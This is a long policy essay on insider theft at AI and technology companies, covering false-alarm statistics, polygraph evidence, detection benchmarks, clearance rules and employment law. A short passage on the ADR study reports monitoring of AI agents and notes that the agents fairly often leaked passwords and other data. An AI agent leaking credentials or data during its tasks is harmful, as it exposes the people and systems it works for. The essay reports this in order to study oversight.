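Even an exact count of revoked clearances would not show how many thefts were prevented. Herbig's 173 known spies over about 60 years average fewer than three a year nationwide. If the real number were ten times as high, it would still be only about 30 a year, compared with roughly a thousand formal cases among contractors alone. Most of the people in those cases therefore could not have been future spies. They had debts, drug problems or undisclosed arrests, and officials may have been right to remove some of them for other reasons, such as unreliability.

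Deterrence is even harder to measure. Someone who expects to fail a background check may never apply for a cleared job, and the director's estimate that 98 percent of cases end favorably covers only people who do apply. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare cleared and uncleared employees who have similar jobs, know equally valuable secrets and are watched equally closely. A company with both kinds of engineer might be able to try this, but thefts at any one company would probably be too rare to give a clear answer.

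## False alarms when few employees are thieves

Formal cases over security clearances far outnumber known spies. Any system that checks many people for something rare produces a similar imbalance, because even an accurate check flags mostly innocent people. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, after the base rate, which is the proportion of guilty people among everyone checked.

### A company of 5,000

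A screen's detection rate is the share of thieves it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of honest employees it flags. Someone reading the list of flagged names needs a third figure, the share of those people who are thieves. Readers can easily confuse this figure with the detection rate, but it can be far lower.

Suppose 5 of a company's 5,000 employees are stealing secrets, and a screen flags 80 percent of thieves and 1 percent of honest employees. It would flag 4 of the 5 thieves and about 50 of the 4,995 honest employees, so about 7 percent of the people flagged would be guilty. The percentage is low because honest employees outnumber thieves by 999 to 1.

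The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Thieves flagged | Honest employees flagged | Share of flagged people who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| Detection rate rises to 100% | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| Detection rate falls to 40% | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| False alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| False alarm rate rises to 5% | 4 | 250 | 2% |
| 50 thieves instead of 5 | 40 | 50 | 45% |
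| 1 thief instead of 5 | 0.8 on average | 50 | 2% |

The odds that a flagged person is guilty equal the odds before the check, multiplied by the detection rate and divided by the false alarm rate. With 5 thieves among 5,000 employees, an 80% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate, the odds are 5/4,995 × 0.80/0.01, or about 1 to 12. Catching every thief would raise those odds by only a quarter, while cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth would raise them tenfold. Ten times as many thieves would have almost the same effect.

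A company can lower the share of false alarms by screening only a group in which thieves are more common, such as employees who resign. Suppose 500 people resign in a year and 4 of the 5 thieves are among them. Applied only to those 500, the same screen would flag about 3 thieves and 5 honest people, so roughly two in five of those flagged would be guilty. The company would miss the thief who stayed, and it might catch the others too late, as it would have with Ding.

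Repeating a check adds false alarms. If a monthly screen flagged a random 1 percent of honest employees each time, it would flag about 570 of them at least once in a year. The real number would be lower, because the same people tend to set off the same alarm. At the typical rate for continuous vetting, this company's employees would generate about 226 new actionable alerts a year. Most might be accurate reports of a debt or an arrest, but even if each of the five thieves set off one, about 98 percent would be unrelated to theft.

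### Six million transfers a day

Monitoring software usually flags events rather than people, and there are far more events. The Wire China reported six million transfers a day at Google. At that volume, a rule that wrongly flags one harmless transfer in 100,000 would produce 60 false alerts a day, or about 22,000 a year. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take 20 hours of work every day.

Many rules are much less precise than that. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Facade*, a paper on a detection system Google uses, that a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent on 10 million events a day would produce 10,000 false alerts a day. They expect analysts would soon ignore the alerts.

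Grouping alerts by person makes the list easier to use. Ding uploaded 129 files on his first day. If a rule had flagged them all, 129 alerts about one engineer would have stood out against 60 scattered among other employees. But Google's filter did not detect his copies.

### The polygraph calculation of 2003

The classic statement of the problem is in the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of lie detector tests for employees in sensitive government jobs. It considers a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, who take a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The committee thought real polygraph screening was less accurate.

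If examiners set the test to be suspicious, it catches 8 of the 10 spies, but 1,598 loyal employees also fail, so only one in 200 people who fail is a spy. If examiners set it to avoid false alarms, just 39 loyal employees fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. The table above changed the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately, but with a given test, lowering one lowers the other. A company can change them separately only by finding a better test.

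The National Research Council found that the number of innocent people flagged for each guilty one depends more on the base rate, the share of those tested who are guilty, than on the test's accuracy or how suspicious the examiners are. That number is about 1,000 times higher when 1 person in 1,000 is guilty than when half are. A test can therefore be useful for questioning criminal suspects but a poor way to screen a workforce. If half of 10,000 suspects were guilty, 83 to 98 percent of those who failed the same test would be guilty.

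False alarms have harmed employees. The CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and the officers involved were in effect suspended, sometimes for years. Many officials also wrongly believed that passing the test cleared a person of suspicion. The committee concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough to rely on for screening employees, though they might deter some people and lead others to confess. Congress directed the Department of Energy to take the committee's review into account when revamping its polygraph program, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009).

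Nobody knows the base rate of spies or trade-secret thieves. The National Research Council pointed to one major spy caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history, but thought that unauthorized disclosures of classified information were far more common. Companies, too, probably have many more employees who keep a few old files than who sell designs to a rival. The figure of 5 thieves in 5,000 could therefore be much too low or much too high, depending on what the company counts as theft.

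### Tests of detection software

Most published tests of insider threat software use synthetic data. The standard benchmark, the CERT Insider Threat Dataset, contains computer-generated email, login and file records for an imaginary organization. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), which introduces a rival synthetic benchmark, notes that CERT's records do not show insiders collecting data in several stages. Kantchelian and colleagues object that the honest employees in the CERT dataset behave too predictably, so software may raise fewer false alarms in tests than it would in a large company.

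*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested similar methods on synthetic and real records. On the CERT data, software that compared people with their own past behavior detected 89 percent of attacks but raised 291 false alarms a day. Combining weak signals before raising an alert cut false alarms to between 1.5 and 5.4 a day, but detected only about half as many attacks.

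The results were much worse on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which included simulated attacks by a team of testers. The software flagged unfamiliar behavior 32,000 times a day, mostly because honest people often log in to a machine for the first time. With a limit of 100 false alarms a day, only one alert detected any of the testers' activity, covering 19 of 169 cases. A company could do better by combining logins with other records, which Canale did not have for Los Alamos.

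*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) reports that requiring several kinds of evidence also reduced false alarms on the CERT data, from about 80 a day to 6. The paper describes the dataset as real, but it is synthetic. Another method in the same comparison raised fewer than one false alarm every two days, but found almost no insiders.

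The best evidence from a real workplace comes from Google. Its Facade system learns which documents, databases and internal sites people with a given job and set of coworkers normally open, then flags access that is unlikely for that person. In a test, 15 employees spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their usual work, such as unpublished AI research and model weights. Kantchelian and colleagues found that if analysts investigated the 10 people Facade ranked most suspicious each day, they would find 3 or 4 of the 15.

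That is impressive in a company with more than 100,000 employees, but over two weeks it would mean 140 investigations, about 40 for each attacker found. With only one attacker and the same chance of detection, the company would have needed about 600 investigations on average to find one. The test assumed that analysts always recognized an attacker they investigated.

Google has used Facade since 2018, so it was running while Ding copied files. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot flag employees for opening sensitive files directly relevant to their jobs, and Google relies on other defenses for this. Ding had this kind of access, whereas the volunteers in the test looked outside their own work and took no data out of the company. The test therefore did not measure how well Facade detects thefts like Ding's.

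### A cheap flag, then an independent check

False alarms are less of a problem if a flag only leads to another check. In the company of 5,000, the screen flagged 4 thieves and about 50 honest people. Suppose investigators then examine everyone flagged, using a method that recognizes 75 percent of thieves and wrongly implicates 5 percent of honest employees. They are left with 3 thieves and two or three honest people, so about 55 percent of those still under suspicion are guilty. The company has made about 54 detailed checks instead of 5,000, but it now misses two of the five thieves, compared with one after the screen alone.

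This works only if the checks make different mistakes. A team that legitimately moves large files might set off both a rule about transfer volume and a rule about cloud storage. If half of the 50 honest people also failed the closer check, the final list would contain 3 thieves and 25 honest people, so only 11 percent of those listed would be guilty.

Doctors use the same approach when they follow a mammogram with a biopsy. The National Research Council noted that no comparable follow-up test was known to be more accurate than the polygraph. Companies are better placed with file theft because they can examine a person's earlier transfers. In December 2023 Google relied instead on Ding's own answers in an interview. If a thief can deny wrongdoing as convincingly as an honest person, an investigator can't use a denial to tell them apart.

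*ADR* (2026) describes staged screening in a working company, though its software monitors AI agents rather than employees. After automated filtering, human reviewers judged 49 percent of the alerts false and 34 percent to be real problems. The other 17 percent were accurate but harmless, mostly because the company's own security testers had caused them. Getting half the alerts right was easier than it would be when looking for thieves, because leaks of passwords and other data were fairly common.

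*When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) uses a mathematical model of decoys meant to attract malicious insiders. In the model, requiring more evidence before an accusation protects innocent employees if nothing else changes. But that advantage can disappear once the company adjusts its decoys and monitoring time to catch the same share of malicious insiders. The best threshold for an accusation depends on how the company weighs the harm of missing a malicious insider against that of accusing an innocent employee.

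### Why birthplace is a poor flag

Anti-discrimination law aside, flagging every employee born abroad would mostly flag innocent people, even though several of the accused in the earlier cases were foreign nationals. Suppose 2,000 of the 5,000 employees were born abroad and, in the best case for the flag, all five thieves are among them. The flag would catch all five thieves and 1,995 innocent people.

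Rare conduct works better. The table compares birthplace with two other flags, using invented numbers for how many people each would identify.

| Flag | Thieves flagged | Honest employees flagged | Share of flagged people who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born abroad | 5 | 1,995 | 0.25% |
| Undeclared company in the employer's field | 2 | 10 | 17% |
| Badge scanned at the office while the laptop is on another continent | 1 | 2 | 33% |

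The comparison doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. Even if 100 honest employees had undeclared companies, 2 percent of the people flagged would be guilty, eight times the figure for birthplace. If 40 percent of employees share a trait, those who have it can be at most two and a half times as likely to be thieves as the average employee, even if every thief has it. Having family abroad is a poor flag for the same reason wherever it is common. In practice these flags would do worse, because not every thief is foreign-born or has relatives abroad.

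Suspicion based on origin could also distort the follow-up. The National Research Council cited evidence that truthful people may react to a polygraph much as liars are expected to if they belong to a stigmatized group or if others believe they are guilty. A polygraph might then wrongly implicate the same people as the original flag. Facade uses an employee's type of job, length of employment and coworkers rather than origin. Kantchelian and colleagues also checked that certain categories of employees were not over-represented among the people it flagged.

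An investigator can also verify an undeclared company or a false location without relying on the suspect's word. If the employer requires disclosure, the employee has broken a rule even if there was no theft, so an inquiry is easier to justify. The location flag has to be narrow, though, or it would also pick up employees who work from home while colleagues scan their badges.

Both flags depend on conduct that may come after the theft has begun, as it did in Ding's case.

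## Applying these rules to AI laboratory staff

A company can treat an undeclared outside business as a warning sign only if it has told its employees to declare such businesses. Employees with security clearances must follow many rules of this kind, but most people who build AI models do not have to, even at companies that work for the military.

### How far the rules already reach

OpenAI provides the clearest public sign that the clearance system has reached the leading AI companies. It has agreed to supply its models for classified use. Cleared OpenAI engineers will help the government, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop", according to *Our agreement with the Department of War*. OpenAI is also hiring people to manage clearances. Its advertisement for a *Personnel Security Specialist* calls for someone who understands the NISPOM and can handle a "high-volume case queue". Its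 advertisement for a *Senior Special Programs Security Manager* describes laying the foundations "to support classified work at scale".

OpenAI does not mention a facility clearance in any of these. It very probably has one or is getting one, since a company normally needs one before its employees can see classified information. There is less evidence about its competitors. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but defense contracts do not always involve classified work. The government publishes no list of cleared companies, and none of the four is known to have disclosed what share of its staff is cleared. The share is probably small, because employers can request clearances only for people who need them to work on a classified contract.

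Clearing one unit of a company changes little for its other staff. Suppose a company trains a model on its ordinary network and then installs a copy on a classified military system. The NISPOM requires the company to monitor the classified system and report on the cleared people who use it, but these requirements don't cover the original model or the researchers who built it. A thief could get much the same weights from either copy. The main exception is suspected espionage, which a cleared company must report to the FBI whoever the suspect is.

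### What Congress has asked of AI suppliers

US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defense act passed that December, requires the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI systems it acquires and to make suppliers follow it. The framework covers a system's source code, weights and training data, and details of the methods used to develop it. A supplier's uncleared researchers handle much of this material every day.

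The section's one clause on insider threats, however, concerns risk "posed to and by the workforce of the Department of Defense" and doesn't mention suppliers' employees. The department could still cover them, because the act also directs it to address the theft of AI systems and to impose security requirements on contractors. Protection for the most capable systems should be similar to that of the government's own national security systems. The act also refers the department to a series of standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, including SP 800-171. That standard already requires companies to screen people before letting them use systems that hold controlled unclassified information, though it doesn't specify how thorough the screening must be.

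According to *CMMC for AI?* (2026), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, the requirements would apply to companies through defense procurement rules and the department's program for certifying contractors' cybersecurity. The act required a progress update to Congress by mid-June 2026 but set no deadline for the framework itself. It also required the department to consider the downsides of slowing AI development.

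The US Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, is more explicit about people. Its definition of a "covered incident" includes attempts to obtain sensitive AI information through "insider threats, compromised personnel, covert affiliations", but only if a foreign adversary or someone acting for it is behind them. Ding's theft might not have counted, because the judge found no sign that his colleagues in China were affiliated with the government.

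### The argument for going further

Extending the clearance rules to AI laboratories makes sense if the secrets matter to national security, insiders are a main source of theft, the rules can expose those insiders, and the burden is acceptable.

The value of these secrets is clearest in the computing power they save. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organization RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, a rival two years behind on methods would need eight times as much computing to match the leader.

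The same rate suggests protecting a small, changing set of recent work. If methods improve this quickly, a stolen one soon goes out of date, whereas a weapon design can stay sensitive for decades. A rival that stole everything today and learned nothing more would be behind by a factor of eight again in two years. This is a weaker reason to protect nothing, because two years may matter a great deal between competing states, and an employee who stays in the job can keep supplying newer material.

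The government can't classify most of these secrets, however important they are. Executive Order 13526 applies only to information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it, which leaves out most of a private company's research.

### Insiders and outsiders

RAND's researchers identified 44 ways to steal AI methods. The experts they consulted worried most about human sources, including employees who accidentally reveal something in conversation. Model weights are large files that a company can keep on a few secured servers, but a method may fit in a few sentences or on a screen that someone glimpses on a train.

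Employees may also be able to see far more than they need. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone with access to the company's code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work (AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026). Most of the code was in one large collection. Its complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it for them. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work, including model weights, separately under strict access controls. According to a court filing, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI's conference room used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

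The experts were judging what attackers could do, not counting thefts, so none of this proves that insiders steal more than hackers do. They also considered attacks through third-party software, which require no help from an employee, feasible for almost any adversary.

Defenders of stricter rules can answer that some of these rules work against both insiders and outsiders. Software that detects unusual access may catch an outsider using a stolen password as well as a dishonest engineer, whereas a background check on the password's owner would not catch the outsider. The threat from outsiders therefore weakens the case for vetting staff more than the case for monitoring computer systems.

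### The kind of insider vetting might find

The claim that clearance rules would expose insiders is the weakest part of the argument. In the seven technology company cases, none of the suspects is known to have had a warning sign in official American records before first taking company material, and few people besides the suspects knew most of the reportable facts.

Those cases mostly involve people who joined under their own names and later planned to leave. A state might instead place someone in a company from the start. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a filing before its stock market listing, said it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". The company also warned that foreign states could pressure employees after they join.

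A clearance investigation includes fingerprints, interviews and proof of citizenship, so it should be much better at exposing a false identity than a secret job in Beijing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider cleared staff a more direct defense against planted agents, "though still imperfect". Few planted agents appear in court records, perhaps because they are rare or because they are good at avoiding arrest. A laboratory can check identities thoroughly without adopting the rest of the clearance system.

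### Researchers born abroad

The citizenship requirement is the largest drawback of these rules. Roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to a count cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026). That figure overstates how many would be ineligible for a clearance, because some have become US citizens and others are Americans who studied overseas. Limiting the most important work to citizens would still exclude a large part of the field. The article also cites a count showing that 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier.

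Excluding them could also help the country the rule was meant to guard against. China actively recruits AI researchers, and someone barred from a project in California could take their skills to a competitor without stealing anything.

Anthropic briefly faced such a policy in June 2026. On June 12 the Commerce Department told the company it needed an export license to give any foreign person access to two of its models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, including its own foreign employees. In a letter two weeks later, the department exempted those employees from the requirement for one of the models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the controls on June 30.

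The order was too broad to protect against insiders because it shut out foreign persons regardless of what they had done. It was also too narrow, because the export rules do not count permanent residents as foreign persons. Ding and the engineer charged at OpenAI were both permanent residents, so a similar order would not have applied to either of them.

Senator Tom Cotton has proposed legislation that would bar citizens of China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia from the national laboratories unless they obtained a waiver, according to the South China Morning Post's *US should consider barring Chinese citizens from its national labs, Senate hears*.

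Just Security proposes vetting foreign employees according to their access. Most would need only a check of their legal status and of government watch lists. People who query unreleased models, or test them for weapons-related knowledge, would also answer questions about regular travel, business ties and continuing contacts in certain countries. The few who could copy raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would go through a process close to a security clearance, with a detailed questionnaire, a review under the SEAD 4 guidelines and continuous vetting.

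This would affect far fewer people than a citizenship rule and would depend heavily on how a company ranks its secrets. Ding took documents about chips and data centers, and there is no public evidence that he could copy a model's weights. A company that reserved its closest checks for people with access to weights might have given him its lightest ones.

### Limits in employment law

A laboratory that preferred citizens would probably break federal law. Section 1324b of Title 8 of the U.S. Code forbids employers to discriminate by citizenship status in hiring and firing. It protects citizens, most permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum, but not workers on temporary visas. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by national origin, including in assignments and promotions.

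Section 1324b allows citizenship discrimination when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it, so a cleared contractor may insist on citizenship for a job that needs a clearance. The exception would not protect a laboratory that adopted the same policy on its own initiative. The Justice Department sued the rocket company SpaceX in 2023, alleging that it had wrongly cited export rules to justify not hiring refugees and asylum recipients. The department dropped the case in 2025, but an employer could hardly count on that outcome.

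Other laws limit how companies investigate people. Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer must get a person's written permission before buying a background report on them, and must give them a copy before using it to reject them. California adds its own rules on disclosure. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not show a candidate a counterintelligence assessment.

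Lyons's concern is reasonable, since a real agent could learn from the report what had exposed them. But most people flagged by a check will be innocent, and the report would let them discover that an investigator had confused them with someone of the same name. Searches by a company's own staff avoid much of the risk of alerting an agent, because the California disclosure rules that Lyons criticized cover reports from third parties.

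The Employee Polygraph Protection Act bars private companies from using polygraphs to screen staff, with narrow exceptions such as an investigation of a specific theft. Monitoring company computers is much easier to justify, particularly if the employer tells staff in advance. Companies have less freedom to monitor employees' private lives. California, for example, generally forbids employers to demand access to personal social media accounts.

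### Waiting times

Czyz told Congress that federal agencies have missed their timeliness goals for nearly every phase of the clearance process, and that the average wait for a first Top Secret clearance grew between fiscal years 2022 and 2025. Adding thousands of AI researchers would lengthen the wait for everyone unless the government also hired more investigators.

Long waits are especially harmful in AI because methods improve quickly. If a researcher waits eight months for access, the methods they were hired to improve may by then need only half as much computing. The company could let new staff start on less sensitive work, as some contractors do, but it would be paying specialists who could not yet do the work they were hired for.

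Most AI laboratory staff would not be eligible for vetting under the present rules, so Congress or the president would have to create a different kind of vetting for unclassified AI work.

### The China Initiative

The government's last large campaign against Chinese economic espionage suggests how new vetting could go wrong. The Justice Department began the China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue trade secret theft, among other threats. Prosecutors also charged university scientists with hiding Chinese jobs or funding from the agencies that paid for their research. Several of these cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Tennessee, in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2022.

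In December 2021, MIT Technology Review identified 77 cases under the Justice Department's China Initiative. Only about a quarter included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the law that covers trade secret theft, and nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. The department ended the initiative two months later. Matthew Olsen, who led its national security division, said that the initiative had helped create a perception that prosecutors applied a lower standard to conduct connected with China, but that genuine national security concerns had driven the cases.

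Apple's and Google's losses show that the threat was real, but the collapsed cases are a warning about duties to disclose, which are also central to the clearance system. A scientist may leave a foreign appointment off a form to hide it, or because the form is unclear. If investigators assume an omission was deliberate, honest people learn to avoid foreign contacts or to say as little as possible about them. A laboratory that wants truthful declarations would do better to explain exactly what staff should report and to respond to a late report with a conversation.

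### RAND's five levels

RAND describes five levels of security, each intended to stop a stronger attacker, and leaves companies to decide which secrets justify the cost. Each level includes the measures of those below it. The table shows what each adds for employees.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Added measures for employees | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | None specific to AI methods | Small |
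| 2 | Professional hackers who are not making a special effort | Exit procedures, security training, protection for whistleblowers | Small |
| 3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Screening of new hires, spot checks, software that looks for unusual behavior | Noticeable |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Travel limits, reports on relationships, mandatory vacations, review of publications | Large |
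| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | Clearances, work only in approved secure places | Very large |

The rules most like SEAD 3 first appear at level 4, and clearances first appear at level 5. An engineer who copies files for a private start-up fits level 3, whose measures a company can carry out without the government. This suggests that clearances would be an expensive response to a case like Ding's, though they might suit a laboratory that expected a determined effort by a foreign intelligence service.

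Most companies may not have got that far. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, a speaker used RAND's earlier scale for protecting model weights to estimate that most leading laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, with a few starting level 4. The speaker acknowledged that no company states its level publicly. When RAND introduced the scale in 2024, its immediate advice was to reduce the number of people who can access weights, set up insider threat programs and hire outsiders to simulate attacks.

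### Steps a company can take alone

Four measures need no clearance and little government help. The table compares them using the dates of Ding's case, in which the main uploads ran from May 21, 2022, to May 2, 2023.

| Measure | When it could first have helped | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring travel and outside work | June 2022, when he received a job offer | He could have lied |
| Searching company registers | October 2023, when he registered his company | Too late to stop the main uploads; names are hard to match |
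| Tighter access to files | Before the first upload | He needed some of the files for his job |
| Checking the records of people who resign | December 26, 2023 | Too late to prevent any upload |

Only tighter access limits could have prevented part of the theft from the beginning. How much they could have prevented depends on how many employees could already open the documents, which the two sides disputed at trial. Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 employees could open many of them. If so, Google could have closed most of those documents to most employees with little disruption, and Ding might have lost access to some of what he took. If access was already limited to people who needed it for their work, as prosecutors alleged, further limits would have interfered with his job. Tighter limits also reduce what any other thief can take, including a hacker with a stolen password, without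 investigating anyone's private life.

Declarations and register searches work better together. An employer learns little from finding a company that the employee has already declared, and employees are more likely to declare truthfully if they know that their employer checks.

Departure checks take little effort because the records already exist, but they must go back far enough. A review of Ding's last 30 days would have found the files he uploaded on December 2, which Google already knew about, and missed everything from the previous spring. Google would have had to look back 19 months to find his first upload.

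### What AI companies say they do

The leading companies have quickly expanded their own defenses. Anthropic had 33 openings for insider-risk work in 2026, up from 14 the year before, and OpenAI had 22, up from 9. Huxiu, a Chinese business news site, reported these counts by Revelio Labs, a firm that analyzes employment data, in *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026). Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year, so filling all 33 at Anthropic would cost roughly $6.6 million to $16.5 million annually. A former Secret Service agent quoted in the article said the companies still could not find enough people.

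In August 2025, OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, to run corporate security. It has also recruited from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", according to Constantin, who cites the Financial Times. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's training covers attempts at romantic entrapment, and that security rules at the leading laboratories include using privacy screens on public transport and wiping whiteboards so that cleaners can't read them. In August 2026, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, one person familiar with the matter told Reuters.

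Anthropic told the Financial Times that it strictly vets its personnel, controls access and monitors insider risk. It has hired people from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff, and several employees must approve access to its core datasets. At Meta, only authorized people can enter the building that houses its main AI laboratory, and even senior vice presidents need approval in advance.

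Most of these details come from the companies or from unnamed people, and outsiders have little way to verify them. Some OpenAI employees doubted that security came first. Will DePue, a researcher who left the company in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI answered that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and foreign states, and that its recent actions show that the program is working.

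Security teams may also have little power over executives. Huxiu reports that they have no veto over executives and that about 90 percent of companies ignore the risk of a compromised executive. The basis for that percentage is unclear, but the Trenchant case, in which the thief oversaw the inquiry into his own theft, shows how damaging this lack of power can be.

### Monitoring and internal critics

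Employers can use the same records to identify thieves and whistleblowers. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" after they accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026). Huxiu, apparently referring to the same dismissals, attributes them to a leak investigation.

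A company has a legitimate interest in stopping leaks of technical secrets, and the three may have broken rules that applied to everyone. But a security team that reports only to management could struggle to distinguish harm to the company's technology from harm to its reputation. Employees who expect retaliation may stop reporting dangers, including suspicious behavior by colleagues. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place whistleblower protection at level 2, before the screening of new hires or behavioral monitoring. Cleared contractors must tell all their staff about federal hotlines that serve a similar purpose, and a laboratory could arrange its own independent channel.

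### What help the government offers

The government has begun to offer companies help with vetting staff without requiring clearances. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave several agencies, including the Defense Department, 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced AI. The help may include threat intelligence, joint exercises that simulate attacks, better protection for data centers and "assisting with personnel vetting". The memorandum doesn't specify which records officials would search or whose names a company could submit.

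IFP, a Washington think tank, has also recommended that the government help advanced AI data centers with personnel screening. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 study, proposed a national program to reach the highest security level, with personnel security as one of its five parts.

Government officials could solve the problem Lyons described by keeping sensitive intelligence to themselves and giving the company only a recommendation about access. The employee might then lose their job because of information that neither they nor the employer had seen. A contractor's employee who loses a clearance is entitled to a statement of reasons and a chance to answer it. The memorandum gives AI laboratory staff no such right, although a partnership agreement could.

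Voluntary help from the government also would not trigger the exception in section 1324b, because an offer of assistance is not a legal requirement. A company could use the government's advice about a particular person's conduct, but not as a pretext for refusing to hire permanent residents.

There is better evidence that the FBI helps once a company suspects someone. Its director, Kash Patel, called protecting American AI "one of our highest counterintelligence priorities" in a statement the US Department of Justice published after the arrest at OpenAI. In Ding's case, agents searched his home the day after Google called them.
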